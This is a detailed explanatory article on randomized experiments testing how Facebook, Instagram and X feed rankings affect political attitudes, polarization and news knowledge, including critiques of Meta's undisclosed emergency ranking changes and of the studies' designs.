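Political posts made up a larger share of the chronological feed, but people probably saw fewer of them in total. Readers told only that political content "increased" might expect the chronological feed to make people more partisan or better informed, but they might expect the opposite if they knew that the number of political posts people saw had probably fallen.

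The effect on attitudes is the sum of both changes. Write Y(feed, use) for a person's average attitude with a given feed and a given amount of use. The trial measured:

effect = Y(chronological, less use) − Y(ranked, normal use)

This splits into two parts:

effect of the mix = Y(chronological, less use) − Y(ranked, less use)

effect of the amount = Y(ranked, less use) − Y(ranked, normal use)

The middle quantity, Y(ranked, less use), appears in both parts and cancels when they are added. No group in the trial had both a ranked feed and reduced use, so the researchers did not measure this quantity. If the new mix raised hostility by 2 points and the lower use reduced it by 2, the trial would show no difference in hostility, as it would if neither had any effect.

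Selecting users afterwards by how they behaved during the experiment can't fill the gap, because it loses the benefit of random assignment. Control users who happened to spend 21% less time on Facebook cut back for reasons of their own, such as a new job or disgust with the election, and those reasons could affect their politics. Comparing only the people whose use stayed the same has a similar problem, because someone who keeps scrolling for just as long through a duller feed is probably more attached to Facebook than the average control user.

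A different design could separate the effect of ranking from the effect of spending less time on the platform. A third randomly assigned group could keep the ranked feed but have a daily limit that reduces its use to the level of the chronological group. This would still be imperfect, since people who are made to use the platform less may resent it, unlike people who simply lose interest.

A legislator who wants to know how a chronological default feed would affect individual users needs only the total effect, including the effect of lower use. Someone who wants to know whether the ranking's choice of posts makes people more partisan needs to separate the effect of the posts from the effect of lower use, and the chronological-feed trial does not allow this.

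### Fewer reshares, fewer like-minded sources

Two companion trials on Facebook had a much smaller effect on usage. In the first, also led by Guess, a random group in a sample of about 23,000 users saw no reshared posts for three months. Their time on Facebook fell by about 5%. Political news dropped from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5%, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by about a third. A larger share of the feed came from Facebook groups and a smaller share from friends.

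Polarization again did not change significantly. The weighted estimate for affective polarization was +0.01 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.04. News knowledge fell by 0.069 SD among participants and by 0.053 SD in the weighted estimate, though the second figure is much less certain. Reshares spread some falsehoods, but more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so people were better informed with it than without it, as Guess explains in Princeton SPIA's account.

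Of the project's trials, the second came closest to changing only the mix of posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports on 23,377 users. For half of them, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed, including nonpolitical ones. The share of posts from these sources fell by about a third, from 53.7% to 36.2%. Time on Facebook did not change significantly, and people saw 255 posts a day instead of 267.

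Most of the space went to sources without a clear political leaning, whose share of the feed rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Uncivil posts fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81%. People partly counteracted the change by becoming more likely to click on, like or comment on each like-minded post they saw, and less likely to react to each post from the other side.

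None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects larger than 0.12 SD on any of them, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. They also looked for groups that reacted more strongly, such as people with extreme views or little digital literacy, and found no significant difference in any of 272 subgroup estimates.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few months in a less like-minded feed would make people less polarized. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a more like-minded feed. The researchers chose to reduce like-minded content for ethical reasons, and they note that an increase might polarize people more than a decrease depolarizes them. The trial also used engagement predictions to rank both groups' feeds. Its baseline is a ranked feed with one added rule, so it tests a particular remedy and not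 the effect of engagement-based ranking.

A trial of political advertising had a similar result. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports on 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, some of whom saw no political ads for the six weeks before the election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

### Paying people to leave

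The deactivation trials used staying off the platform as the baseline. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for the six weeks before the election. The others could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so that both groups would experience deactivating and being paid. The comparison therefore covers the last five weeks.

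Not everyone stayed away. On a typical day in those weeks, about 15% to 20% of the deactivation group used the platform, compared with around 90% of the control group. Allcott and colleagues estimated the effect on people whom the payment induced to leave, using a graded version of the division that turns an intention-to-treat effect into an effect on compliers. Each person gets a compliance score:

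compliance = (control group's average share of days used − this person's share) / control group's average share

If the control group used Facebook on 90% of days and a participant used it on 18%, the participant's compliance score is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.90 = 0.8. Dividing the difference in outcomes between the assigned groups by their difference in average compliance gives the effect of not using the platform at all, without labeling each person a complete user or a complete abstainer.

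Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 SD (interval −0.062 to 0.000), and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003). Neither result met the preregistered significance threshold after correction for multiple outcomes. The intervals for issue polarization exclude effects larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, and those for turnout exclude effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points.

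The clearest effects were on knowledge and participation. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 SD lower on knowledge of recent news, but they may have become 0.042 SD better at telling true statements from false ones that were circulating. These effects are hard to see in the combined knowledge index because they partly offset each other. Political participation fell by 0.167 SD, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. In a separate analysis that Iyer summarizes, leaving Facebook improved an index of emotional state by 0.060 SD.

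The news result offers a rough check on the chronological-feed trial. If giving up Facebook lowers news knowledge by 0.098 SD, and the loss is proportional to the reduction in use, a 21% cut in use should lower it by about 0.02 SD. The chronological feed lowered participants' news knowledge by 0.035 SD. Lower use could therefore account for more than half of that loss and, within the margin of error, all of it. Proportionality is a strong assumption, and the two samples differed, so this estimate can't replace a trial that varies the amount of use and the mix of content separately.

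The ranking's effect could be larger than the effect of deactivation, even though leaving Facebook removes the ranking along with everything else. Contact with friends and groups could make people slightly less polarized while the ranking makes them slightly more so, and deactivation would measure only the net effect. The result also depends on what people do instead, and for many participants the baseline was a different set of feeds. Those who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, roughly a quarter of the 43 minutes that the control group spent on Facebook's app. Those who left Instagram moved about half of their Instagram time to other social apps.

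Allcott and colleagues stress that the results apply to people willing to deactivate their accounts for the money offered. Facebook users had to click on an invitation, consent, agree to deactivate and complete a survey, and fewer than 20,000 of the 10.6 million invited ended up in the main sample. People who wouldn't give up Facebook for $150 might be the ones it affects most.

### The 63 emergency changes

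Meta changed Facebook's ranking during the chronological-feed trial, although the control group was supposed to have the ordinary ranking. In a memo about the election, Facebook says it took "break glass" measures before and after Election Day to slow the spread of content that might violate its rules, and calls them blunt instruments for crises. Meta made 63 such changes to the feed, and the paper on the trial did not report them.

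Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that this undermines one of the trial's findings. Guess and his co-authors had reported a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Readers could conclude that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. Using a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% starting on election day, 3 November, and stayed lower until March 2021. They conclude that a considerable part of the 40.9% difference may have come from temporary measures.

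If the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy posts for every 59 in the ranked feed, and the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's number by 24%, the ranked feed would have shown about 78 (59 / 0.76) without them. That is 22% less than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. On these assumptions, the emergency changes explain about half of the difference between the feeds, and the ordinary ranking explains the rest.

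The assumptions behind the 24% correction could make it too large or too small. The fall began 40 days into the 91-day trial, so a 24% correction for the whole period is too large. Some emergency measures may also have reduced untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, so they would explain less of the gap between the feeds. But the measures began before Election Day, so the "before" period in Bagchi's comparison was not entirely normal. Another study from the Meta project, which Iyer summarizes, found that views of the most widely shared misinformation fell to almost nothing in the two weeks before the vote. If emergency measures had already lowered the starting point, 24% understates their effect.

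The 24% also comes from comparing two periods without a control group. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their dates don't match the trial's and that they define untrustworthy content differently. They count links to outlets with poor ratings for factual reporting, while the trial counted posts from users with two or more reports against them. They don't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did, because Meta hasn't published this. The abstract of the published letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, claims to "demonstrate" that the measures reduced misinformation in the control group. The evidence supports the more careful wording in the text, that the measures may have reduced it.

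In their reply, Guess and his co-authors distinguished the trial's validity from how far its results generalize. They are right that the trial was valid. Both groups were studied over the same three months, and users were assigned to feeds at random. The difference between the groups is therefore a fair estimate of how switching to a chronological feed affected those users in that period, even though the ranked feed was changing. The estimate is an average over several versions of the ranking.

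Bagchi and colleagues have the stronger case on generalization. The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but few readers would have guessed that Facebook itself ran a different system for part of the trial and later dropped it. The claim that Facebook's ranking reduces exposure to untrustworthy sources is safe only for late 2020.

The dispute is less relevant to attitudes, because Bagchi and colleagues measured views of news and not polarization. An unusually restrained ranking could have made the two feeds' effects more similar than in a normal year, which would make the null result less informative. Alternatively, the measures could have made no difference to how people felt about the other party. *Science*, which had published the paper, ran an editorial drawing attention to the problem, according to a Wall Street Journal report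 reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

### Independence by permission

The academics could hardly have discovered the extent of these changes on their own, because they depended on Meta to tell them what the ranked feed was. This is the most concrete example of a broader worry about the project, which its official observer had raised when the first papers came out.

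Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the collaboration for three years and sat in on more than 500 hours of meetings. He called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that the project should not be a model for later ones, because its independence was "independence by permission". He explains what this meant in practice in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

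Meta paid for the studies, but not for the academics' time. The academics didn't have the raw data on individual users, but they could check the code and watch over a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. Meta could refuse a design on legal or privacy grounds, and it also turned down proposals for new kinds of feed. The academics could therefore compare the existing ranking with chronological order, but they couldn't test a ranking of their own.

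Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. Wagner couldn't confirm this, but one incident is consistent with it. An academic team asked for data on who was connected to whom and was told no. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the academics could have used network data, since another team was working with a version of it. This might have been a misunderstanding.

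The order of publication is similarly ambiguous. Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing the papers on them first. As a result, the first headlines were largely about null results. But the academics had their own reasons to agree, because experiments are quicker to analyze than the project's larger descriptive studies and editors at prestigious journals like them.

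Nobody has shown that Meta altered a result, and the safeguards against this were strong. The academics controlled the text, Meta had agreed in advance that it couldn't block publication, and both sides had committed to an analysis plan. These safeguards protected the findings but had much less effect on which questions the researchers could ask or how the platform operated during the study. Bagchi and colleagues point out that the academics preregistered their trial, while Meta didn't have to register changes to its ranking. A company that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its feed. There is no evidence that Meta made the emergency changes for this reason, and the disputed election is enough to explain them.

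Meta was also free to interpret the results in public. Nick Clegg, then one of its top executives, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization". Several of the academics disagreed strenuously with Clegg's account, according to CJR, and so did Wagner. *Science* headlined its coverage "Wired to Split", and Meta asked it to add a question mark. Neither Clegg's account nor the headline fits the experiments very well, since they found no significant effect on polarization in either direction over a few months in people who had used the platforms for years.

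Guess defends the collaboration as a successful model because the companies hold the data and there was no other way to get them. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reports that others involved warned against repeating it on the same terms. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger doubts that academic studies can keep up, however good their access, because the platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat an experiment. Munger would therefore have regulators require companies to measure and disclose their own effects.

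Disclosure would help with the problem that Bagchi and colleagues identified, since a dated record of ranking changes would let readers see how the control group's feeds were ranked. But it wouldn't let outsiders test a feed that a company doesn't want to test. Researchers have started to run such tests without permission. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reordered the feeds of 1,256 people on X during the 2024 campaign without involving the company. Their sample was about a twentieth the size of Guess's Facebook sample, and their trial lasted ten days instead of three months.

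## Turning X's algorithm on and turning it off

Outsiders can test X's own ranking without the company's permission, because X lets every user choose between a ranked feed and a feed limited to the accounts they follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run a field experiment in the summer of 2023. They paid American users to stay on one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Turning the ranking on made people's political opinions more conservative on average, but turning it off had no comparable effect.

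The ranked feed was X's "For you" tab, which reorders posts from followed accounts, hides some of them and adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The baseline was the "Following" tab, which was chronological at the time.

### Two experiments in one

The polling company YouGov recruited people from its US panel who said they used X at least several times a month. After completing a survey, participants were randomly assigned a feed to use, with equal odds. They could earn $2.50 by keeping to that feed and returning for a second survey.

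In the first survey, 76% of participants said they already used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned about half of each group to switch feeds, which gave them two experiments. One compared 580 people who switched the ranking on with 626 who stayed on the chronological feed. The other compared 1,841 people who switched the ranking off with 1,918 who kept it. The split between the two experiments was not random, since it depended on which feed people had used before the study.

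| Answers after seven weeks | Kept chronological | Switched ranking on | Kept ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Match with Republican priorities (0 to 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |

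Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the ranking on raised the score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. It raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points and lowered the share with a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points. Among those who switched the ranking off, none of the four differences was statistically significant or as large as 2 points.

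The researchers also combined related questions into indexes. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD (interval 0.03 to 0.25) and the index of all policy and news attitudes by 0.12 SD (0.04 to 0.21). The effect on attitudes would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which was not quite significant, and moved the attitude index by only 0.02 SD in the conservative direction.

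The ranking changed people's opinions on particular issues, but neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization (hostility toward the other party). The estimates for an index of the two were within 0.005 SD of zero, with margins of error of roughly 0.04 SD or less. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is too rigid to change in a few weeks, while opinions about a current event are easier to influence.

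The researchers asked about Trump, Ukraine and policy priorities only in the second survey, so they could not observe any individual's opinion changing. When they write that opinions "shifted", they mean that the groups differed at the end. Random assignment makes this comparison fair, but earlier answers to the same questions would have made the estimates more precise and shown whether the two fairly small groups of chronological-feed users already differed by chance.

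### How the ranking could outlast itself

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the accounts that people follow. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The researchers then used Meta's language model Llama 3 to label the posts by political leaning and account type.

Posts in the ranked feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed (13,212 against 2,781). The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the ranked feed, an increase of about a fifth, while the share of liberal posts was only 1.0 point higher. The share from political activists was 5.9 points higher, and the share from news organizations was 15.5 points lower, a drop of more than half. The ranked feed still had more liberal posts (33%) than conservative ones (17%), in a sample with more than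 twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

The ranking then affected whom people followed. Among the chronological-feed users who let the researchers look up their accounts, those who switched the ranking on followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 SD) and more conservative activists in particular (by 0.18 SD). The researchers found no significant change for liberal accounts or news outlets. The posts that the ranked feed adds from unfamiliar accounts probably matter here, because people rarely follow an account they have never come across.

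Following new accounts changes the chronological feed too. The extension recorded both feeds for each person, so the researchers could see what people would have seen if they had returned to the chronological feed after seven weeks on the ranked one. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9.0 points higher (interval 2.6 to 15.5) than in those of people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. The share from conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. There was no such difference at the start of the study.

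People who turned the ranking off kept following much the same kinds of accounts. Their new feeds had more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but the share of conservative content didn't change significantly.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the effect on opinions. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end. If they were typical of the sample, about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed. Participants chose whom to follow, so some may have followed conservative activists because their opinions had already changed. The loss of news was also a much larger change to the feed than the gain in conservative posts, and it might have affected opinions even if nobody had followed anyone new.

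The effects on opinions came from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Yet the ranking raised the conservative share of political posts more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and Independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). The amount of added conservative content therefore can't explain the effects by itself. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and Independents were more receptive to this content, though they say their sample is too small to compare subgroups reliably.

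### Why removing a ranking does not measure what adding it did

The first section's definition of an effect used two possible scores, one for each system. If past exposure has lasting effects, there are four. Write Y(before, now) for a person's score given the feed they used before the study and the feed they use now. Then:

effect of switching on = Y(chronological, ranked) − Y(chronological, chronological)

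effect of switching off = Y(ranked, chronological) − Y(ranked, ranked)

If only the current feed matters, turning the algorithm on and turning it off have effects of the same size with opposite signs, so either experiment is enough. The two effects can differ by any amount if the earlier feed still matters.

Suppose a user scores 50 on a scale of conservative opinion. The ranked feed introduces her to several activists, she follows three of them, and her score rises to 53. She then switches back to a chronological feed. She still follows the three activists and sees their posts, and her score stays at 53. A trial that turned the ranking off for half of a group of such users would find a score of 53 in both halves and detect no effect, even though the ranking had raised everyone's score by 3 points.

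The same thing could happen without any new follows, because people may stay persuaded. Someone who decided in August that the investigations were unfair may still think so in October, whatever the feed contains. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of the changed follow list. Researchers could do so by switching the ranking off for a group of users and restoring the old follow lists of a random half of them.

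No group in the experiment had the ranking switched on and then off again. The evidence for persistence comes from the feeds that the first group would have returned to, and from a different set of people who were already using the ranked feed. For most people who started on the chronological feed, the experiment probably measured renewed exposure to the ranked one, rather than the "initial exposure" that Gauthier and colleagues describe in their abstract. The ranked feed was the default, so these people had actively chosen the chronological feed, and many had presumably seen the ranked one before. Celia Díaz Catalán, one of four outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that the experiment provides no information about how the algorithm would affect someone new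 to the platform.

The 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram also tested switching the algorithm off, so its null result couldn't show that years of ranking had left people's politics unchanged. The X experiment makes this objection practical rather than just theoretical, because switching the algorithm on had a detectable effect there even though switching it off did not.

But this doesn't show that Facebook's ranking had a hidden effect of the same kind. The Meta trial's best-known result was about affective polarization, which didn't change on X even when the ranking was switched on. If feed rankings don't affect party hostility within a few months, whether they are switched on or off, persistence isn't needed to explain the Meta result.

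Persistence matters more for opinions on issues. The Meta trial measured issue polarization, which wouldn't change if a ranking moved everyone the same distance to the right. Gauthier and colleagues also see some support in the Facebook deactivation trial, where leaving the platform reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect did not meet the preregistered significance threshold.

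### Whether the two effects really differ

Switching X's algorithm on raised engagement by 0.140 SD, which was statistically significant, and switching it off lowered engagement by 0.055 SD, which was not. The difference in size between the two effects, 0.085 SD, is not significant either. The published figures imply a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.065 SD for that difference, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.21 SD, and the two effects could easily be equal in size.

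The attitude index is different. Gauthier and colleagues put formal tests of symmetry in their supplement, and the estimates in the main paper are enough for a rough version. If the effects were symmetrical, adding them together would give about zero. The actual sum is 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 SD. The P values imply standard errors of about 0.043 for switching on and 0.023 for switching off. Because the two experiments used different people, the standard error of the sum is:

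√(0.043² + 0.023²) ≈ 0.049

The sum is 2.9 times its standard error (P ≈ 0.004), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry in attitudes.

The switching-off experiment had more participants than the switching-on experiment, so a small sample doesn't explain its null result either. Its 95% interval for the attitude index runs from about −0.03 to 0.06 SD, which rules out a leftward shift even a quarter as large as the rightward shift from switching on.

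A more serious reason for caution is that the researchers may not have planned to report the two experiments separately. Hodler (2023) registered the study in advance, under the title *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, as a comparison of two groups, one with each feed. The registration's public fields don't mention dividing people by the feed they started with, but some fields are hidden. Philine Widmer, another of the researchers, told PsyPost they had expected some effect on attitudes, but not such a one-directional one.

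The division makes a big difference to the result. Without it, the effect of the ranked feed compared with the chronological one would be roughly an average of the two experiments, weighted by their share of participants:

0.24 × 0.124 + 0.76 × (−0.017) ≈ 0.017 SD

The second term is negative because it reverses the effect of switching the algorithm off. This average has a margin of error of about 0.04 SD, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The same data could have led to another headline saying that a feed algorithm has no political effect.

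Dividing the sample by starting feed was still legitimate, because the researchers recorded each person's feed before assigning a new one. Averaging the two experiments would also make little sense if turning the algorithm on and turning it off have different effects. But an unexpected pattern in the smaller experiment needs to be replicated more than a predicted one would.

### Who started on which feed

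Even a real asymmetry might come from differences between the users who started on each feed. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older than those who started on the algorithmic one and more likely to be white. More of them had a college education (63% against 56%) and used X for hard news (73% against 68%). Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other, and the results held. They also predicted each user's starting feed from the user's traits. The effects didn't vary significantly with the predicted starting feed, only with the actual one.

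These checks cover only the traits the researchers measured. People who choose to avoid the ranked feed may care more about control than other users do, and may also react differently when paid to use it. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could contribute to the asymmetry. Researchers could settle the question by randomizing people's history as well. They could switch the ranking on for a group of chronological-feed users, wait seven weeks, and then switch it off for a random half.

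The results for the four groups in the earlier table fit the persistence explanation quite well. The three groups that had used the ranked feed, either during the study or before it, gave similar political answers, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed answered differently. But if the accounts people follow explain this, then seven weeks of ranking had about the same effect on new users as possibly years of ranking had on the others. Either the effect reaches its limit very quickly, or the two kinds of users would have differed anyway and the similarity is partly a coincidence.

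Because the researchers worked independently of X, they also had limited information about people's behavior. They had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they used, and 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. Participants had some reason to exaggerate, since they had been promised money for complying. The extension showed 89% using the assigned feed, but it covered only participants who had agreed to install it.

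Poor compliance usually makes an effect look smaller, so it is unlikely to explain the effect of turning the algorithm on. It could hide an effect of turning the algorithm off if people quietly returned to the ranked feed. But about three-quarters of them would have had to return to shrink an effect of −0.12 SD to −0.03 SD, which is hard to reconcile with either compliance figure.

Dropout seems to be a smaller problem. About a fifth of participants never completed the second survey, and the rates were nearly identical for the two assigned feeds. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than people who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%). Gauthier and colleagues used Lee bounds to check how much this difference could matter. This method removes the surplus respondents from the group with less dropout, assuming first that they had the highest scores and then that they had the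 lowest. The surplus is only about 2% of the group, and the researchers conclude that dropout doesn't drive their results.

The experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain consider the study rigorous, and no formal critique or reanalysis seems to have appeared. They disagree with some of the press coverage mainly over how to interpret the results. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues that the ranking promotes whatever is most engaging, and that the most engaging political content in this setting happened to be more conservative. If so, the same kind of ranking could move opinions to the left in another country or another year. The results fit both this explanation and a deliberate preference for conservative posts, because the experiment measured only what the ranking selected and what followed.

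### How X's ranking has changed since 2023

X published its ranking code a few months before the experiment but didn't keep it up to date, according to Social Media Today, so outsiders can't check which version ranked the participants' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues list possible unannounced changes among their limitations.

X has since replaced most of the system. Musk says ranking has been "purely AI" since November 2025. The code X released in January 2026 uses a model that learns from each user's history of likes, replies and shares. The model is based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI. According to PPC Land, X's engineers wrote that they had removed every hand-engineered feature and most of the manual rules.

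Although X has published more code, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the newer code less transparent than it might seem. He notes that earlier versions directly revealed a preference for Musk's own posts, whereas a trained model now controls the selection. A preference that a model learns from data isn't written as a rule in the code, so readers can detect it only from the model's behavior.

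The changes continued through 2026. In July, X began to boost posts from people who follow each other, according to Hutchinson's *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (2026). That month it also fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts that users didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). Such posts are central to Gauthier and colleagues' proposed explanation, so the fix alone could change the result of a new trial.

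On 13 August, X published the weights it actually uses, along with its filters. Copying a link to a post now counts 40 times as much as a like, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). In October, Musk announced two more changes. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide) describes them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

The baseline has changed too. Social Media Today reports that since November 2025, Grok has also ranked the "Following" tab by default, using what X calls "predicted engagement and relevance to you". Musk said users could still get an unfiltered chronological feed, but in February 2026 a PiunikaWeb writer couldn't find the option on an Android phone.

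Giving participants the same instructions today would therefore not repeat the 2023 experiment. Participants who used the "Following" tab with its default settings would get another ranked feed, so the trial would have no chronological baseline.

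## Experiments that replace one ranking rule with another

Experiments that pay people to switch tabs can compare only the feeds that X already offers. To test a ranking rule that no platform offers, researchers can reorder the posts in each participant's browser. The control group sees the platform's ordinary ranking, while the other group sees that ranking modified by the researchers' rule.

### Reordering a feed inside the browser

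Participants install a browser extension, a small program that can change web pages before they appear. When someone opens X, the browser requests posts from X's server, which sends about 35 at a time. The extension holds this batch and sends the text to the researchers' server. There, one language model picks out the political posts and a larger one scores them. The server returns the posts in a new order, and the browser displays them as if X had sent them that way. Piccardi and colleagues describe the method in a guide for other researchers and have released their code.

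In their experiment on X, this added about three seconds when the feed first loaded. A slower feed could discourage people by itself, so the control group's posts went through the same process and came back in their original order. Only 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned the delay afterwards.

The extension mostly works with posts that the platform has already selected. Moving one of these posts down is easy, but showing people more posts of a particular kind is harder because researchers can't see the posts that X didn't select. They have to collect posts from chosen accounts, take them from other participants' feeds or write their own. The method therefore can't show what a feed would look like if a different rule were applied to all the available posts.

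### Hostile posts moved down or up

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, the preprint of their *Science* paper, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe how they used the method to change how much political hostility people saw. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as dislike of the other party, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and refusal to accept facts that favor the other side. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the change.

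Two experiments ran side by side, each with its own control group. One moved hostile posts down the feed (727 people) and the other added more of them (529 people). Both lasted ten days, with the new ranking applied only in the last seven.

The extension moved some posts far down the feed but didn't delete any. A post in third place that expressed five of the eight attitudes dropped 150 places, which is more than the 94 posts the median participant saw in a day. In the other experiment, the extension inserted hostile posts that X had recently recommended to other participants with the same political leaning.

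| Difference from the control group (95% interval) | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the experiment | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

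The last three rows use scales from 0 to 100. Both intervals for warmth on the day after the experiment only just exclude zero, so neither experiment is very convincing alone. Together, they are more convincing because separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If both measured the same effect, the combined estimate is about 2.3 degrees, with a margin of error of 1.5. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

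Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in affective polarization in the United States. But they surveyed people the day after the experiment and didn't check whether the shifts lasted. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in the questions inside the feed. In the first experiment, the control group answered these questions right after a hostile post, while the other group answered them at the same point in the feed without a hostile post just before, so the answers partly reflect an immediate reaction.

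Participants probably didn't adjust their answers to please the researchers. About three-quarters said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, and the others guessed at changes that hadn't happened. Visits, time on X, likes and reshares also didn't differ significantly.

Moving hostile posts down also reduced the share of political posts in the feed, by a rough calculation from 32% to about 25%. Some of the extra warmth could therefore come from seeing less politics of any kind rather than less hostility. A third group that lost the same number of civil political posts would have separated the two explanations.

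### Five rules on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook and Reddit as well as X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep the default rankings or to get one of five new ranking rules on every platform the participants used. Three of the rules came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two. Two of the five relied on "bridging" posts, which here meant posts showing qualities like curiosity, compassion and careful reasoning.

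| Rule | Affective polarization (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move bridging posts up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Move bridging posts up and toxic posts down | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties would probably value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
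| Add news from credible outlets | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but three of the rules started only in October. By the last survey, participants had seen feeds ranked by those rules for about three months, and by the other two for about four. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take roughly three months to adjust to a new ranking, and suspect the effect they measured had stabilized.

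Taken together, the five rules reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, with an interval of roughly 0.003 to 0.05. This is close to the estimated 0.031 SD reduction from leaving Facebook before the 2020 election. Two of the rules had statistically significant effects individually: the one that also moved toxic posts down and the one that added news. All five estimates were reductions, but this is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide, because every rule was compared with the same control group.

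The overall result is fragile. Its P value is about 0.02, but a simple correction for the ten preregistered main outcomes would require a P value below 0.005. The rules also worsened user experience, and that effect does meet the stricter threshold. An index of experiences, such as learning something useful or seeing content that was "bad for the world", worsened by 0.038 SD. Adding news and defying stereotypes caused most of this decline, and one of them was also among the two rules that reduced polarization most.

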